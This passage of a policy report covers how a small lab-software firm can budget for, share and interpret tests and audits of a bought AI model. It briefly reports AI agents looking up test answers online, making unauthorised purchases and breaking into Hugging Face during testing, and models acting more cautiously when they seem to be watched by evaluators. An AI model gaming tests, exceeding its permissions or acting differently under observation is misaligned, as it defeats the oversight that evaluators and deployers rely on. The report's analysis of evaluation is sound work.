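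### Spending $10,000 or $100,000

To plan its budget, the laboratory firm first needs to know the price of one test. Suppose the model receives 5,000 tokens of instructions, documents and messages in a typical conversation and produces 1,000. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million tokens received and $50 per million produced. At those prices, a conversation costs 10 cents, or 16 cents if an AI grades it. The firm's 200,000 live conversations a month would cost $20,000, twice its whole testing budget.

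In the plans below, staff time costs $50 an hour, a lawyer $300, and an outside specialist $150. Staff time is included because the biologists could otherwise be working for customers. All three rates are invented, though the first is close to the average wage implied by the GDPval estimate.

| Work | $10,000 plan | $100,000 plan | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the provider's results, list harms and set limits | $700 | $700 | Which tests the firm needs |
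| Get legal advice on contracts and terms of use | $900 | $900 | Whether the firm may run them |
| Replay past conversations with an AI grader | $530 for 3,000 | $5,300 for 30,000 | With no failures, that those the grader can spot are rarer than 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000 |
| Have a biologist read a random sample of the answers | $1,000 for 300 | $10,000 for 3,000 | With no failures, that those a biologist can spot are rarer than 1 in 100, or 1 in 1,000 |
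| Prepare 200 harmless troubleshooting problems | $1,760 | $1,760 | How the new model compares with the old one |
| Send 500 requests to the product and the bare model | $960 | $960 | Whether the product gives more harmful answers |
| Test draft orders against fixed rules | $800 | $800 | Whether the rules catch bad orders |
| Run the 200 problems every week for a year | $1,660 | $1,660 | Whether the service has changed |
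| Repeat the replay, the reading and the 500 requests after an update | $1,690, once | $30,920, twice | Whether the results still hold |
| Pay experts to write 50 harder problems | None | $21,500 | How well the model does on tasks closer to the threat |
| Test 60 novices for a day | None | $9,600 | Whether the assistant helps novices a great deal on paper |
| Hire a biosecurity specialist for 106 hours | None | $15,900 | Whether alarming answers would really help an attacker |

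About 70% of the smaller budget pays for people, even though the firm saves money by having a model draft the 200 problems from old laboratory records. A biologist would spend ten minutes checking each problem. The plan takes about 120 hours of staff time, slightly more than many of the pairs in Singapore's pilot needed. If the provider supplied a formal safety case, reviewing it would take more hours than the plan allows for reading.

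The replay is the best value because, for $530, it gives the firm evidence about its own customers that no provider could supply. The biologist's sample is small, but it doesn't depend on the grader. If the grader misses every invented control experiment that sounds plausible, its 3,000 clean grades are no evidence of how often these occur. A biologist who checks 300 answers and finds none can still conclude that they probably occur in fewer than one conversation in 100.

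Setting the model to a higher reasoning effort could raise these figures. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra produces about 27,000 tokens per task at maximum effort. At that length, replaying 3,000 conversations would cost more than $4,000 before grading. The firm should choose its product's effort level before setting the testing budget.

The smaller plan pays for only one repeat. New versions of Fable arrive only months apart, so a firm that followed every release would soon run out of money. It should save the repeat for an update it can't avoid.

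If these tests go well, the firm can reasonably let the new model answer questions and draft routine orders for approval. It still has to rely on the provider's test results for dangerous capabilities.

With ten times the money, the firm could lower its upper limit on failures by a factor of ten, from 200 a month to 20 for failures the AI grader can detect. The study of novices would give half of them the assistant and compare how many in each group solved a set of written problems. With 30 people in each group, the study would usually detect an increase in the success rate from 20% to 55%, but it would miss an increase to 35% about three times in four.

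Even with the extra money, the specialist could judge only the answers that got through the provider's safeguards. The money would buy much better evidence about common and moderately rare mistakes, but only slightly better evidence about catastrophic misuse.

### Replacing experts with AI

A small firm could try to save most of this labour by having AI write the tests, run them and read the results. Having AI grade 3,000 answers costs about $180 at the prices above, while paying a biologist to spend four minutes on each would cost $10,000.

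Language models can find problems in test records that a score doesn't show. For their leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search the records of agents' runs. They found agents looking up the answers to a test online and using the wrong credit card to book flights. They also found that one agent's software contained examples from the test, which made its results worthless. They had already paid for those runs. A firm should have AI read the records of a small trial before it pays for the full test.

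The researchers checked a sample of the flagged records by hand, which shows how often the AI raised a false alarm but not how many problems it missed. In their later work on open-world tests, Kapoor and colleagues warn that records can run to hundreds of millions of tokens and that no automated search is sure to find everything important. To estimate how many problems the AI missed, someone who knows the subject has to read some of the records it passed. The laboratory firm's biologist should therefore read a random sample of answers, not just the flagged ones.

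Deciding what to test is harder to automate. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may get less from AI because they can't recognise a wrong answer or don't know what to ask next. In their trial, the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. A firm without an evaluation specialist could have the same trouble when it uses AI to design its tests. The AI might write 200 fluent questions that all miss the main danger, and an AI grader that makes the same mistakes as the tested model could approve wrong answers.

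AI is therefore a good substitute for many hours of expert reading, if an expert checks a sample. It is a much weaker substitute for a person when deciding what would count as harm, which takes only a few hours. A firm with $10,000 should use its limited expert time for those decisions.

### Who has the capacity to test

Surveys of small firms mostly cover whether they use AI, not whether they test it. *The SME AI adoption blueprint*, which Canada's industry department (ISED) publishes for the G7, cites an OECD survey of four G7 countries in which half of small and medium-sized firms said their employees lacked the skills to use generative AI. This is only indirect evidence about testing, but a company whose staff struggle to use a model will probably struggle to evaluate one. The laboratory firm is probably more capable than most, since it already builds an AI product and employs people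 who can judge the answers.

Hospitals provide a more direct measure, although for a different kind of AI. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, about 65% of which used predictive models, for example to estimate which patients were likely to get worse. Of those hospitals, 61% had used their own data to test the models for accuracy, and 44% for bias, according to McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*. The figures are self-reported and three years old, and they don't cover chatbots or dangerous capabilities.

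The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that testing was more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger group or had developed their own models. Nong's team suggests that other hospitals might not test for reasons such as cost, a lack of technical skill or no financial incentive. Some may also underestimate the harm or think that nobody requires them to test.

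Hospitals that buy a model probably need local tests more than those that build one, because the seller may have developed it for different patients. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* gives the example of a model that the health software company Epic sold for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Outside researchers measured its AUROC at 0.63, far below the advertised performance. An AUROC of 0.63 means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would give the higher risk score to the one with sepsis 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

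Like a poorly funded hospital, the laboratory firm bought its model and has no evaluation specialist. But it sells to many laboratories, so it can spread the cost of one test across them, which a single rural hospital can't do.

### Whether small firms should have to test

A duty to test weighs more heavily on small firms because much of the cost is fixed. Under the 3/n rule, a firm needs the same number of tests without a failure to show that its failure rate is below a given level, whether it handles 200,000 conversations a month or 20 million. Spread over a month's conversations, $10,000 of testing costs the smaller firm five cents each and the larger firm a twentieth of a cent. ISED says that AI costs in general also weigh more heavily on small firms, and that unclear rules can lead these firms either to avoid AI or to use it unsafely. It recommends simpler guidance and shared resources.

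However, a small firm can also do serious harm. A single customer who gets real help with a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe, even if the firm has few other customers. If large companies had to test and small ones didn't, an attacker would have a reason to look for a small company with weak checks. A scientist whose experiment fails because of an invented result is harmed just as much whether the seller is small or large.

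For ordinary mistakes, a rule that sets the same failure rate for every firm favours large firms, because they spread the same testing cost over more customers, while a rule that limits the number of people harmed requires more of large firms. To keep failures to 200 a month, the firm with 20 million conversations would need a rate below one in 100,000, and about 300,000 tests without a failure to show it. A reasonable compromise would be to set a minimum standard that every customer can expect and require more testing as use grows.

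A firm's small size is a poor reason to exempt it from rules on catastrophic misuse, but requiring it to run its own capability tests would achieve little, because even $100,000 doesn't buy the access or the kind of study needed. The duty to test belongs mainly with the provider, which has the unrestricted model and can spread the cost over thousands of deployers. The small firm can still check who its users are, keep the provider's safeguards in place, limit what the assistant may do and report suspicious requests. These measures need some staff time but no evaluation specialist.

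Neither the G7 blueprint nor the hospital survey measured how a testing duty would affect small AI companies, so we can't tell from them how many would close, withdraw products or only have to fill in forms. The hospital results suggest that the least wealthy organisations could struggle to meet such a duty without help. Nong wants policymakers to ensure that every hospital can evaluate its models, and the case for helping small AI firms is similar. It would be wasteful for hundreds of them to spend $10,000 each repeating the same tests on the same model.

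## Using tests run by institutes, independent evaluators and shared services

A test of a model costs the same whether one company uses the result or thousands do. Participants' pay in the eight-week novice trial by Hong and colleagues would come to about $450,000, or 45 times the laboratory firm's testing budget. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models had more than 18,000 customer organisations by late 2023. If they had split that amount equally, each would have paid about $25.

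### Why no deployer pays for everyone

A test is worth running if its total value to the deployers that could use the result exceeds its cost, but a deployer acting alone will pay for it only if the result is worth more to it than the test costs. If the trial were worth $1,000 to each of 18,000 customers, it would be worth $18 million in total, but no single customer would have a reason to buy it if it cost more than $1,000.

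Economists call such a result a public good, because firms can read it whether or not they paid for it. Even if each firm's share were only $25, a firm would do best by letting the others pay. A very large deployer might find the test worth its full price, but it would then have little reason to publish the result and help its competitors. It might also be unable to buy the access it needed. The provider can spread the cost over all its customers through its prices, but it is judging its own product. That leaves mainly governments and donors to pay for independent tests.

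Publishing a test can also ruin it. Manheim points out in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that test questions and answers can end up in a new model's training data, and that developers often aim for better scores on known tests even without such a leak. Replacements can be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes a request to the testing company EquiStamp for a harder cybersecurity test, built on serious software flaws that nobody has published. Information about one flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 might cost $1 million to $2 million. Its owner would then have to keep the flaws secret, so deployers would have to trust a test they couldn't read.

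### What a small firm can get today

The laboratory firm can draw on four kinds of shared testing.

| Source | What the firm can get | Who pays | Testers' access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Published results and guidance | Taxpayers | Sometimes a version with its filters off, if the provider agrees |
| Independent evaluators | Published reports, or a paid test of its own product | Donors, providers or clients | Anything from a customer's interface to employee-like access |
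| Open software and benchmarks | Free software, sample questions and grades for some models | Governments and member companies, while users pay for their own model calls | For the firm's own tests, the firm's own access |
| Subsidised facilities and sandboxes | Help with testing the finished product | Governments, often with a contribution from the firm | Usually the firm's own access |

Government institutes can offer the firm evidence it could not produce itself, such as AISI's tests of OpenAI models with their cyber filters off. But the firm can't choose what the institutes test. AISI's result on breaking into company networks does little to show whether an assistant will help somebody grow a pathogen, and a firm that rents a cheaper, less capable model may find that no institute has tested it.

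Governments are trying to make results easier to compare. In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026), a network of institutes from nine countries and the EU, issued its first joint guidance for outside evaluators. American testing is harder for deployers to use. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that almost nobody knew what was in the framework the US government uses to evaluate new models. The group Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of records, but they revealed very little of the framework. If a model is on sale, a deployer can infer that the government didn't block it, but can't tell which dangers anyone tested for.

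The best-known open test software is Inspect, which AISI released in 2024. A user supplies questions, connects a model or a finished application, and chooses how to score the answers, and Inspect records every exchange. The laboratory firm could use it to run its 200 troubleshooting problems on the old and new models, and anyone with the same files could repeat the test. Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI, the US government's testing institute, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to check them, and he wants more public, standardised tools of this sort. Inspect is free, but it doesn't give the firm any more access to the model, so if a filter blocks a question, it records only that the question was blocked.

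AILuminate is a common benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. The first version, released in December 2024, had 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, including weapons capable of mass harm. MLCommons kept half the prompts hidden so that developers couldn't train on them. If those 12,000 were spread evenly, each hazard had about 1,000, so even a perfect score on one hazard would only suggest a failure rate below 0.3%. Most of the grades compare a system with reference models, so a middling grade means the system is roughly as safe as its peers, however safe they are. The benchmark tests for harmful answers, not for invented control experiments.

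Subsidised facilities are better suited to testing a particular product. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox matches deployers with testing firms, as its pilot did. Many tests in the pilot took 50 to 100 hours, which would cost $7,500 to $15,000 at $150 an hour, so the laboratory firm should find out who pays the tester before it applies. Since 2023 the EU and its member states have funded testing and experimentation facilities for AI in healthcare, manufacturing, agriculture and cities, with reduced prices for small firms. A general laboratory assistant may not fit any of these fields. The AI Act also provides for national regulatory sandboxes, where a firm can develop and test a product under a regulator's supervision. These are generally free for small firms.

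A subsidy can make up for the firm's lack of money and expertise, but it doesn't get the tester past the provider's safeguards. A test at one of these facilities is therefore much better evidence about bad orders and invented results than about biological weapons.

### How independent evaluators work in 2026

An independent evaluator may have better access than a customer and still have too little time to use it. Some evaluators told Axios in summer 2026 that they were getting days with a new model instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limit. Charnock and colleagues proposed giving evaluators at least 20 business days. In AISI's hardest cyber test, the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours. Twelve such runs in a row would take almost eight days, and a tight usage limit could stop an evaluator from running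 them at the same time.

Evaluators find it hard to insist on better terms because providers give them access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side", Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. An evaluator that depends on a provider for future access has a reason to phrase its findings gently, even if the provider pays it nothing. METR has said that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Some White House officials and AI executives nevertheless consider the existing evaluators too close to those companies, and people do move between the evaluators and the companies. Companies and safety officials reply that the field is small and that former employees of these companies are well suited to evaluating models.

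Customers often can't see the terms of outside assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes assessments done under confidential contracts. It also describes companies updating their models without a new outside test.

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get employee-like access to an AI developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) dates the first one, by METR, to March 2026. It argues for more because most outside evaluators have tested models only through external interfaces before release. Such tests would have missed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. Embedded assessments mainly cover dangers inside the developer, so the laboratory firm could learn something from a good result about how carefully its provider works, but little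 about its own assistant.

Embedding outside evaluators in an AI company also creates problems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish. Anthropic could still remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited about 30 AI companies, says that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them.

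These arrangements may soon become more common, though not necessarily more secure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the agreement nonbinding.

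Congress could replace voluntary cooperation with a legal duty. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals under which a new regulator would set up evaluations of advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones. The MONITOR and FRONTIER acts would rely on independent organisations to do the checking. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. None of the three is law, so the laboratory firm can't rely on them.

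### Minimum conditions, and why access isn't enough

A group of evaluators formed the AI Evaluator Forum, whose standard AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. The laboratory firm can check any report it reads against the same three criteria. It should find out who paid for the evaluation and whether the provider could influence the result, what version of the model the evaluators had and for how long, and whether they were free to publish what they found. If the report omits this information, the firm shouldn't give it much more weight than the provider's own system card.

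A test can meet minimum conditions and still be uninformative. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to ensure that evaluations are useful now that major companies have promised to let evaluators see their operations. Access makes certain tests possible, but to produce evidence, evaluators also need a precise question, a test that could come out either way, enough time to run it and the expertise to interpret the result.

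Chiodo says, with some exaggeration, that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, because auditors mainly need to talk to people. A million documents can at least be searched, but a deployer could easily make the mistake he is warning about and be reassured by how much access an evaluator had. A report that an evaluator spent six weeks inside a company with full access doesn't establish that the model can't help with a pathogen unless somebody tested that.

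An evaluator with ordinary access who finds a serious fault has good evidence of that fault. The firm should therefore worry about evaluators' access mostly when they report finding nothing.

### What happens after a bad finding

If an institute reports that a model gives dangerous help and the provider then releases an update, the laboratory firm would like to assume that the provider fixed the problem. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, examines how often there is public evidence of such fixes. Stephen Casper, who led the paper on black-box audits discussed earlier, wrote it with three colleagues.

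Researchers collected 1,120 findings about leading models from 449 reports, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. Of these findings, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might amount to a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. The researchers judged 179 of the 211 significant enough to need a response. For 154 of those (86%), they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211, only one of them through binding action.

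The 86% covers findings with no public response explicitly linked to them, so it may include faults that companies fixed quietly, perhaps for security reasons. A deployer can't see quiet fixes, so it should assume that a published fault is still there until the provider documents a fix or the deployer has tested for it.

Better evaluations alone wouldn't solve this problem. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a duty to fix what the testers find and a clear division of responsibilities. Deployers can apply modest pressure by asking their provider about a particular finding before they renew a contract. A twelve-person firm acting alone probably won't have much effect, but a trade association might.

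### The planned standards authority

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed setting up a body that would make outside testing more uniform. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body in July 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American brokerage firms. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports.

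Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The lack of government oversight is a large departure from the FINRA model, since FINRA answers to a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

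The body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and approving outside auditors. It was still undecided in September whether the body would also test models itself, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on a Chinese financial news site. The working group expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of evaluations. Some people feared that the body could hinder competitors, especially developers of open models. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

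The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and had not announced a launch by early December, so the laboratory firm cannot use it yet. If it launches, common test methods would make it easier to compare models from different providers, which is difficult now. The firm would still want to know whether the authority could punish a member that failed a test, but nobody has set out its powers.

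### How a sound result fails to transfer

A shared result can be correct and still mislead the firm, because the firm sells a different system from the one evaluators tested. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the form of the prompt, the model's settings and the environment it runs in as part of what a test measures. If any of these changes, the old score describes a system that differs slightly or greatly from the firm's.

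Safeguards are the most obvious case. AISI's result for GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, applies only with the cyber filters off.

The version a company builds on can differ from the one evaluators tested, even when both have the same name. METR and AISI both tested early or pre-release versions of Mythos 5.2, and a provider can keep changing a model after the evaluators finish. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* warns that a system that passed last month may behave differently today.

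Test results in one language may not hold in another, because a model and its filters may have had much less training in some languages than in others. MLCommons wrote separate French prompts for AILuminate instead of assuming that its English results would apply. Suppose a shared English test finds that the laboratory firm's assistant invents results in one conversation out of 1,000, but the rate in Portuguese is one out of 100. If a tenth of the firm's 200,000 monthly conversations are in Portuguese and the rest are in English, it will have about 180 failures a month in English and 200 in Portuguese. That is 380 in total, when the English test would have led the firm to expect 200.

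Gupta and colleagues found that models made unsafe tool calls for requests they had refused in chat. A shared test of chat answers is therefore poor evidence of whether an assistant that uses tools to draft orders is safe.

In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that leading models also behaved differently when researchers changed the user's apparent identity but kept the task the same. When the user appeared to be an employee of an AI company, models tended to answer more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning, Krywko reports. The effects were small on average. But a professional evaluator is likely to resemble such an employee more than an ordinary user, such as a laboratory technician, does, and newer models' reasoning no longer shows when they have recognised someone.

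A firm's small doubts about whether a test result applies to its product can add up to a large one. If the firm is 90% sure that the result carries over for each of four factors (safeguards, model version, language and tools), and the four doubts are independent, it should be only about 66% sure that the result applies overall.

### Checks before relying on someone else's test

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading an AI evaluation as scientists read an experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. For the laboratory firm, this leads to a short list of questions:

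1. Did the test measure the harm the firm is worried about, or something easier to measure?
2. Which version did the evaluators test, on what date, and at what reasoning effort?
3. Were the safeguards on, and are they the ones the firm's users will meet?
4. Did the test use the languages, instructions and tools that the product uses?
5. Who paid, who could edit the report, and how long did the evaluators have?
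6. If they found a fault, has the provider documented a fix?

Some of the answers will be missing, but the firm can partly make up for this by repeating a small part of the test on its own product, if the evaluators have published some of its harmless questions. Suppose the evaluators report that a model solves 80% of a set of laboratory problems. If the result carries over, the firm's assistant should solve about 40 out of 50 similar problems, and would solve 34 or fewer only about 3% of the time. A score of 34 would be a good reason to find out what differs before relying on the rest of the report. A score of 40 would be weaker evidence that the result carries over, because the published questions may have been in the model's training data.

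This check would cost a few dollars in model calls and take a biologist an afternoon. It doesn't work for dangerous questions, so for those the firm has to rely on the evaluators' conditions matching its own. If it can't establish that they match, it should treat the result as provisional.

### If everyone relies on the same test

If thousands of deployers rely on one test, they could all make the same mistake. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of missing a certain fault. If 1,000 deployers each ran an independent test with that miss rate, about 200 would miss the fault, but the other 800 could warn them. If all 1,000 relied on one shared test, there would be a 20% chance that they all missed it.

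Several shared tests would reduce this risk at far less cost than 1,000 private ones, as long as they don't have the same weakness. Let m be the chance that one test misses the fault for reasons of its own, and q the chance that a weakness common to all the tests hides it. With k tests, the chance that all of them miss it is

q + (1 − q)mᵏ

If each test independently has a 20% chance (m) of missing a fault, to use invented numbers, three tests would all miss it only 0.8% of the time. If there is also a 10% chance (q) that a common weakness makes every test miss the fault, all three would miss it about 10.7% of the time, and adding more tests with that weakness could not bring the figure below 10%. Evaluators could share a weakness if they all used the same AI grader, asked questions only in English, or tested a model that recognises evaluations.

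This is a problem for anyone who wants to standardise testing completely. Common methods make results comparable, and open software lets outsiders find errors that a private evaluator might miss. But with a single official test, every developer would aim at the same target, and every deployer would miss whatever dangers the test missed. It would be better to standardise how evaluators report their methods and conditions, and to pay at least two or three teams to design their tests separately.

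Deployers can add some of the variety in tests themselves. The laboratory firm's replayed conversations and troubleshooting problems come from its own customers and records, so they are unlikely to share all the weaknesses of an institute's test. The firm should keep running these tests even if free shared results get much better, and it should tell its provider and other deployers when it finds a fault that the shared tests missed.

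## What certificates and audit reports tell a deployer

If the laboratory firm asks its provider whether the new model is safe, the sales team may send a certificate or an audit report instead of test results. Both are assurance reports, meaning statements about an organisation or product that an outside assessor writes for others to rely on. The assessor may have examined how a company manages its AI work, how it protects customers' data, or how one product behaves. The first two can be examined without sending the model a prompt.

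### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management of AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. Under the standard, the organisation plans its controls, carries them out, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. ISO (2023) says the standard covers risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

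Separate certification bodies, such as BSI, do the auditing. BSI's page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also advertises audits for AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI products. ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for certification bodies on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest, liability and financing, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*. The initial audit has two stages, typically one to three months apart, and auditors return for surveillance audits before the certificate is due for renewal, according to StartISO's *Module 5*, a guide for applicants.

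An auditor might check that a provider has a written procedure for assessing each new model, that a named person approves the release, and that records exist for the latest release. A provider could follow such a procedure and still release a model that helps with weapons, because ISO/IEC 42001 includes no test for dangerous capabilities. The audit firm Sensiba thinks the standard does its job well but notes that it doesn't measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work. Sensiba has a commercial interest here because it sells audits for AIUC-1, but ISO's own description of its standard supports the point.

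A certificate may also cover only part of a company. Explore Agentic's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* lists IBM among the certificate holders in April 2026, but IBM's certificate covers only its Granite models.

### SOC 2 and the protection of data

System and Organization Controls (SOC) is a family of examinations designed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant examines how a service company protects its customers' information. In *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, a Journal of Accountancy interview, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki stresses that SOC 2 results in an accountant's opinion, not a certification. The opinion carries the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. The examination can cover one or more of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality,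 and privacy, so two companies with clean reports may have had quite different things examined.

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period, usually six months or more, as TrustCloud explains. Pawlicki recommends a new examination every year.

In a SOC 2 examination, the accountant judges whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the company met its own service commitments and system requirements, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). A provider that has promised to encrypt customers' files can expect the accountant to check the encryption. SOC 2 doesn't require anyone to test what information the model can provide about pathogens.

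A Type 2 report gives the laboratory firm good evidence about one harm on its list, the leak of a customer's confidential results. The firm couldn't produce this evidence itself because it can't inspect the provider's servers or interview the provider's staff.

### AIUC-1 and tests of a product

AIUC-1 involves testing a finished product. The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025 for AI agents. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, auditors accredited by AIUC assess the controls, and AIUC itself runs the technical tests and issues the certificate.

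AIUC-1 certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). AIUC looks for gaps, helps the company close them, and attacks the agent with test prompts. The auditor then reviews the evidence. The certificate lasts 12 months, with new technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

These tests cover much of what worries the laboratory firm. They check for harmful answers, invented answers, answers outside the product's purpose and unauthorised use of tools. The standard also provides for tests of further risks that the company itself lists, so the firm could add the risk that the assistant invents control experiments. Before letting the assistant order reagents, the firm could learn a good deal from an outsider's attempts to make the assistant place a forbidden order.

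For AIUC-1's requirement on catastrophic misuse, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers, the main evidence is "Results of testing from foundation model developer on CBRN capabilities and mitigations". Monitoring conversations for signs of weapons development is optional. The requirement on cyberattacks also relies on the developer's results. A buyer who traces the certificate's evidence on the most severe dangers will therefore find the provider's system card.

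AI Era's *AIUC-1* cites an announcement by the software company UiPath that mentions more than 2,000 risk scenarios. If an agent passed 2,000 independent tests without a failure, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.15% for attacks like those in the tests. The limit for any one kind of failure would be higher because only some of the scenarios would test for it.

AI Era lists UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs as certificate holders, and all three sell agents. If a model provider had its own agent certified, the certificate wouldn't cover an assistant that another company built on the same model.

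### Suppliers left out of the report

The laboratory firm might rent its model through a cloud company that resells it, so the assistant would depend on two suppliers. A SOC 2 report can use the inclusive method, in which the auditor also tests the supplier's controls and needs its cooperation, or the carve-out method, which excludes the supplier's services from the examination. Under the carve-out method, the audited company must still describe those services and the controls it expects the supplier to have, as Schneider Downs' *How subservice organizations are presented in SOC reports* explains.

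Carve-outs are by far the more common choice, according to Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports*, because each company can then keep its own audit scope and timetable. The customer has to learn about the supplier another way, usually by asking for the supplier's own SOC report, which may in turn carve out another supplier.

A report's conclusions may also depend on the customer operating certain controls, known to accountants as complementary user entity controls. Open Exam Prep's *22.3 Service Organizations, SOC Reports, and CUECs* gives the example of a payroll company that calculates wages correctly only if its customer approves changes to employee records and reviews the payroll before release. Mondaq's *The evolution of SOC reporting* describes a 2024 study in which SOC 2 reports listed an average of 8.9 such controls.

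For an AI service, the list might include protecting the secret key that lets the customer's software use the model. If the laboratory firm accidentally published its key, strangers could use the model through the firm's account. The provider's clean report would still be correct, because the firm was responsible for keeping the key secret.

### Five clean documents and an untested capability

Suppose the provider, the reseller and the laboratory firm hold five documents between them, all written honestly and none reporting a problem. A university is thinking of buying the assistant, and its safety officer wants to know whether a new technician could use it to grow a dangerous organism.

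| Document | What the assessor examined | Where the question about pathogens goes |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether the provider follows its procedures for managing AI risks | To the provider's own testers |
| Provider's SOC 2 report | Who can reach its servers and customers' data | Nowhere, as it is outside the scope |
| Reseller's SOC 2 report | Whether it keeps customers' data separate | Nowhere, and the report carves out the provider |
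| Firm's SOC 2 report | Who can reach the laboratories' documents | Nowhere, and the report carves out both suppliers |
| Firm's AIUC-1 certificate | How the assistant responds to attacks and uses its tools | To the provider's published results |

The provider tested the bare model, but nobody has tested whether the assistant, with the university's own protocols to draw on, would help this technician when a culture keeps dying. The AIUC-1 tests could have covered this, but the firm didn't list it as a risk.

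None of the five assessments could have found this fault, even though the assessors made no mistakes. The five clean documents are therefore not evidence on this question, so the safety officer should be just as suspicious after reading them as before.

### What to read before relying on a certificate

The scope should identify the product in enough detail for a buyer to recognise it. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides what to submit. If the laboratory firm earned a certificate while its assistant only answered questions, the certificate wouldn't cover the version that orders supplies.

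The dates on certificates and reports matter more for AI than for most of what accountants examine. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about ten weeks after Fable 5.1, so a one-year certificate could easily still be valid after the model it covers has been replaced. AIUC recommends reassessing the affected controls after a change of model, instructions, tools or permissions. Zeltser suggests asking for the latest quarterly test results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. The period covered by a SOC 2 report may also have ended months ago. Companies often cover the gap with a "bridge letter", but Open Exam Prep points out that such a letter isn't audit evidence.

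A buyer should next look for exclusions and exceptions. Exclusions include suppliers the audit did not cover and controls left to the customer. Exceptions are cases where a control failed the auditor's test, and a report can list several and still end with a favourable opinion. For example, the auditor might find that two of 25 former employees could still log in, which would be serious if they could switch off the biology filter but minor if they could reach only the company's holiday calendar.

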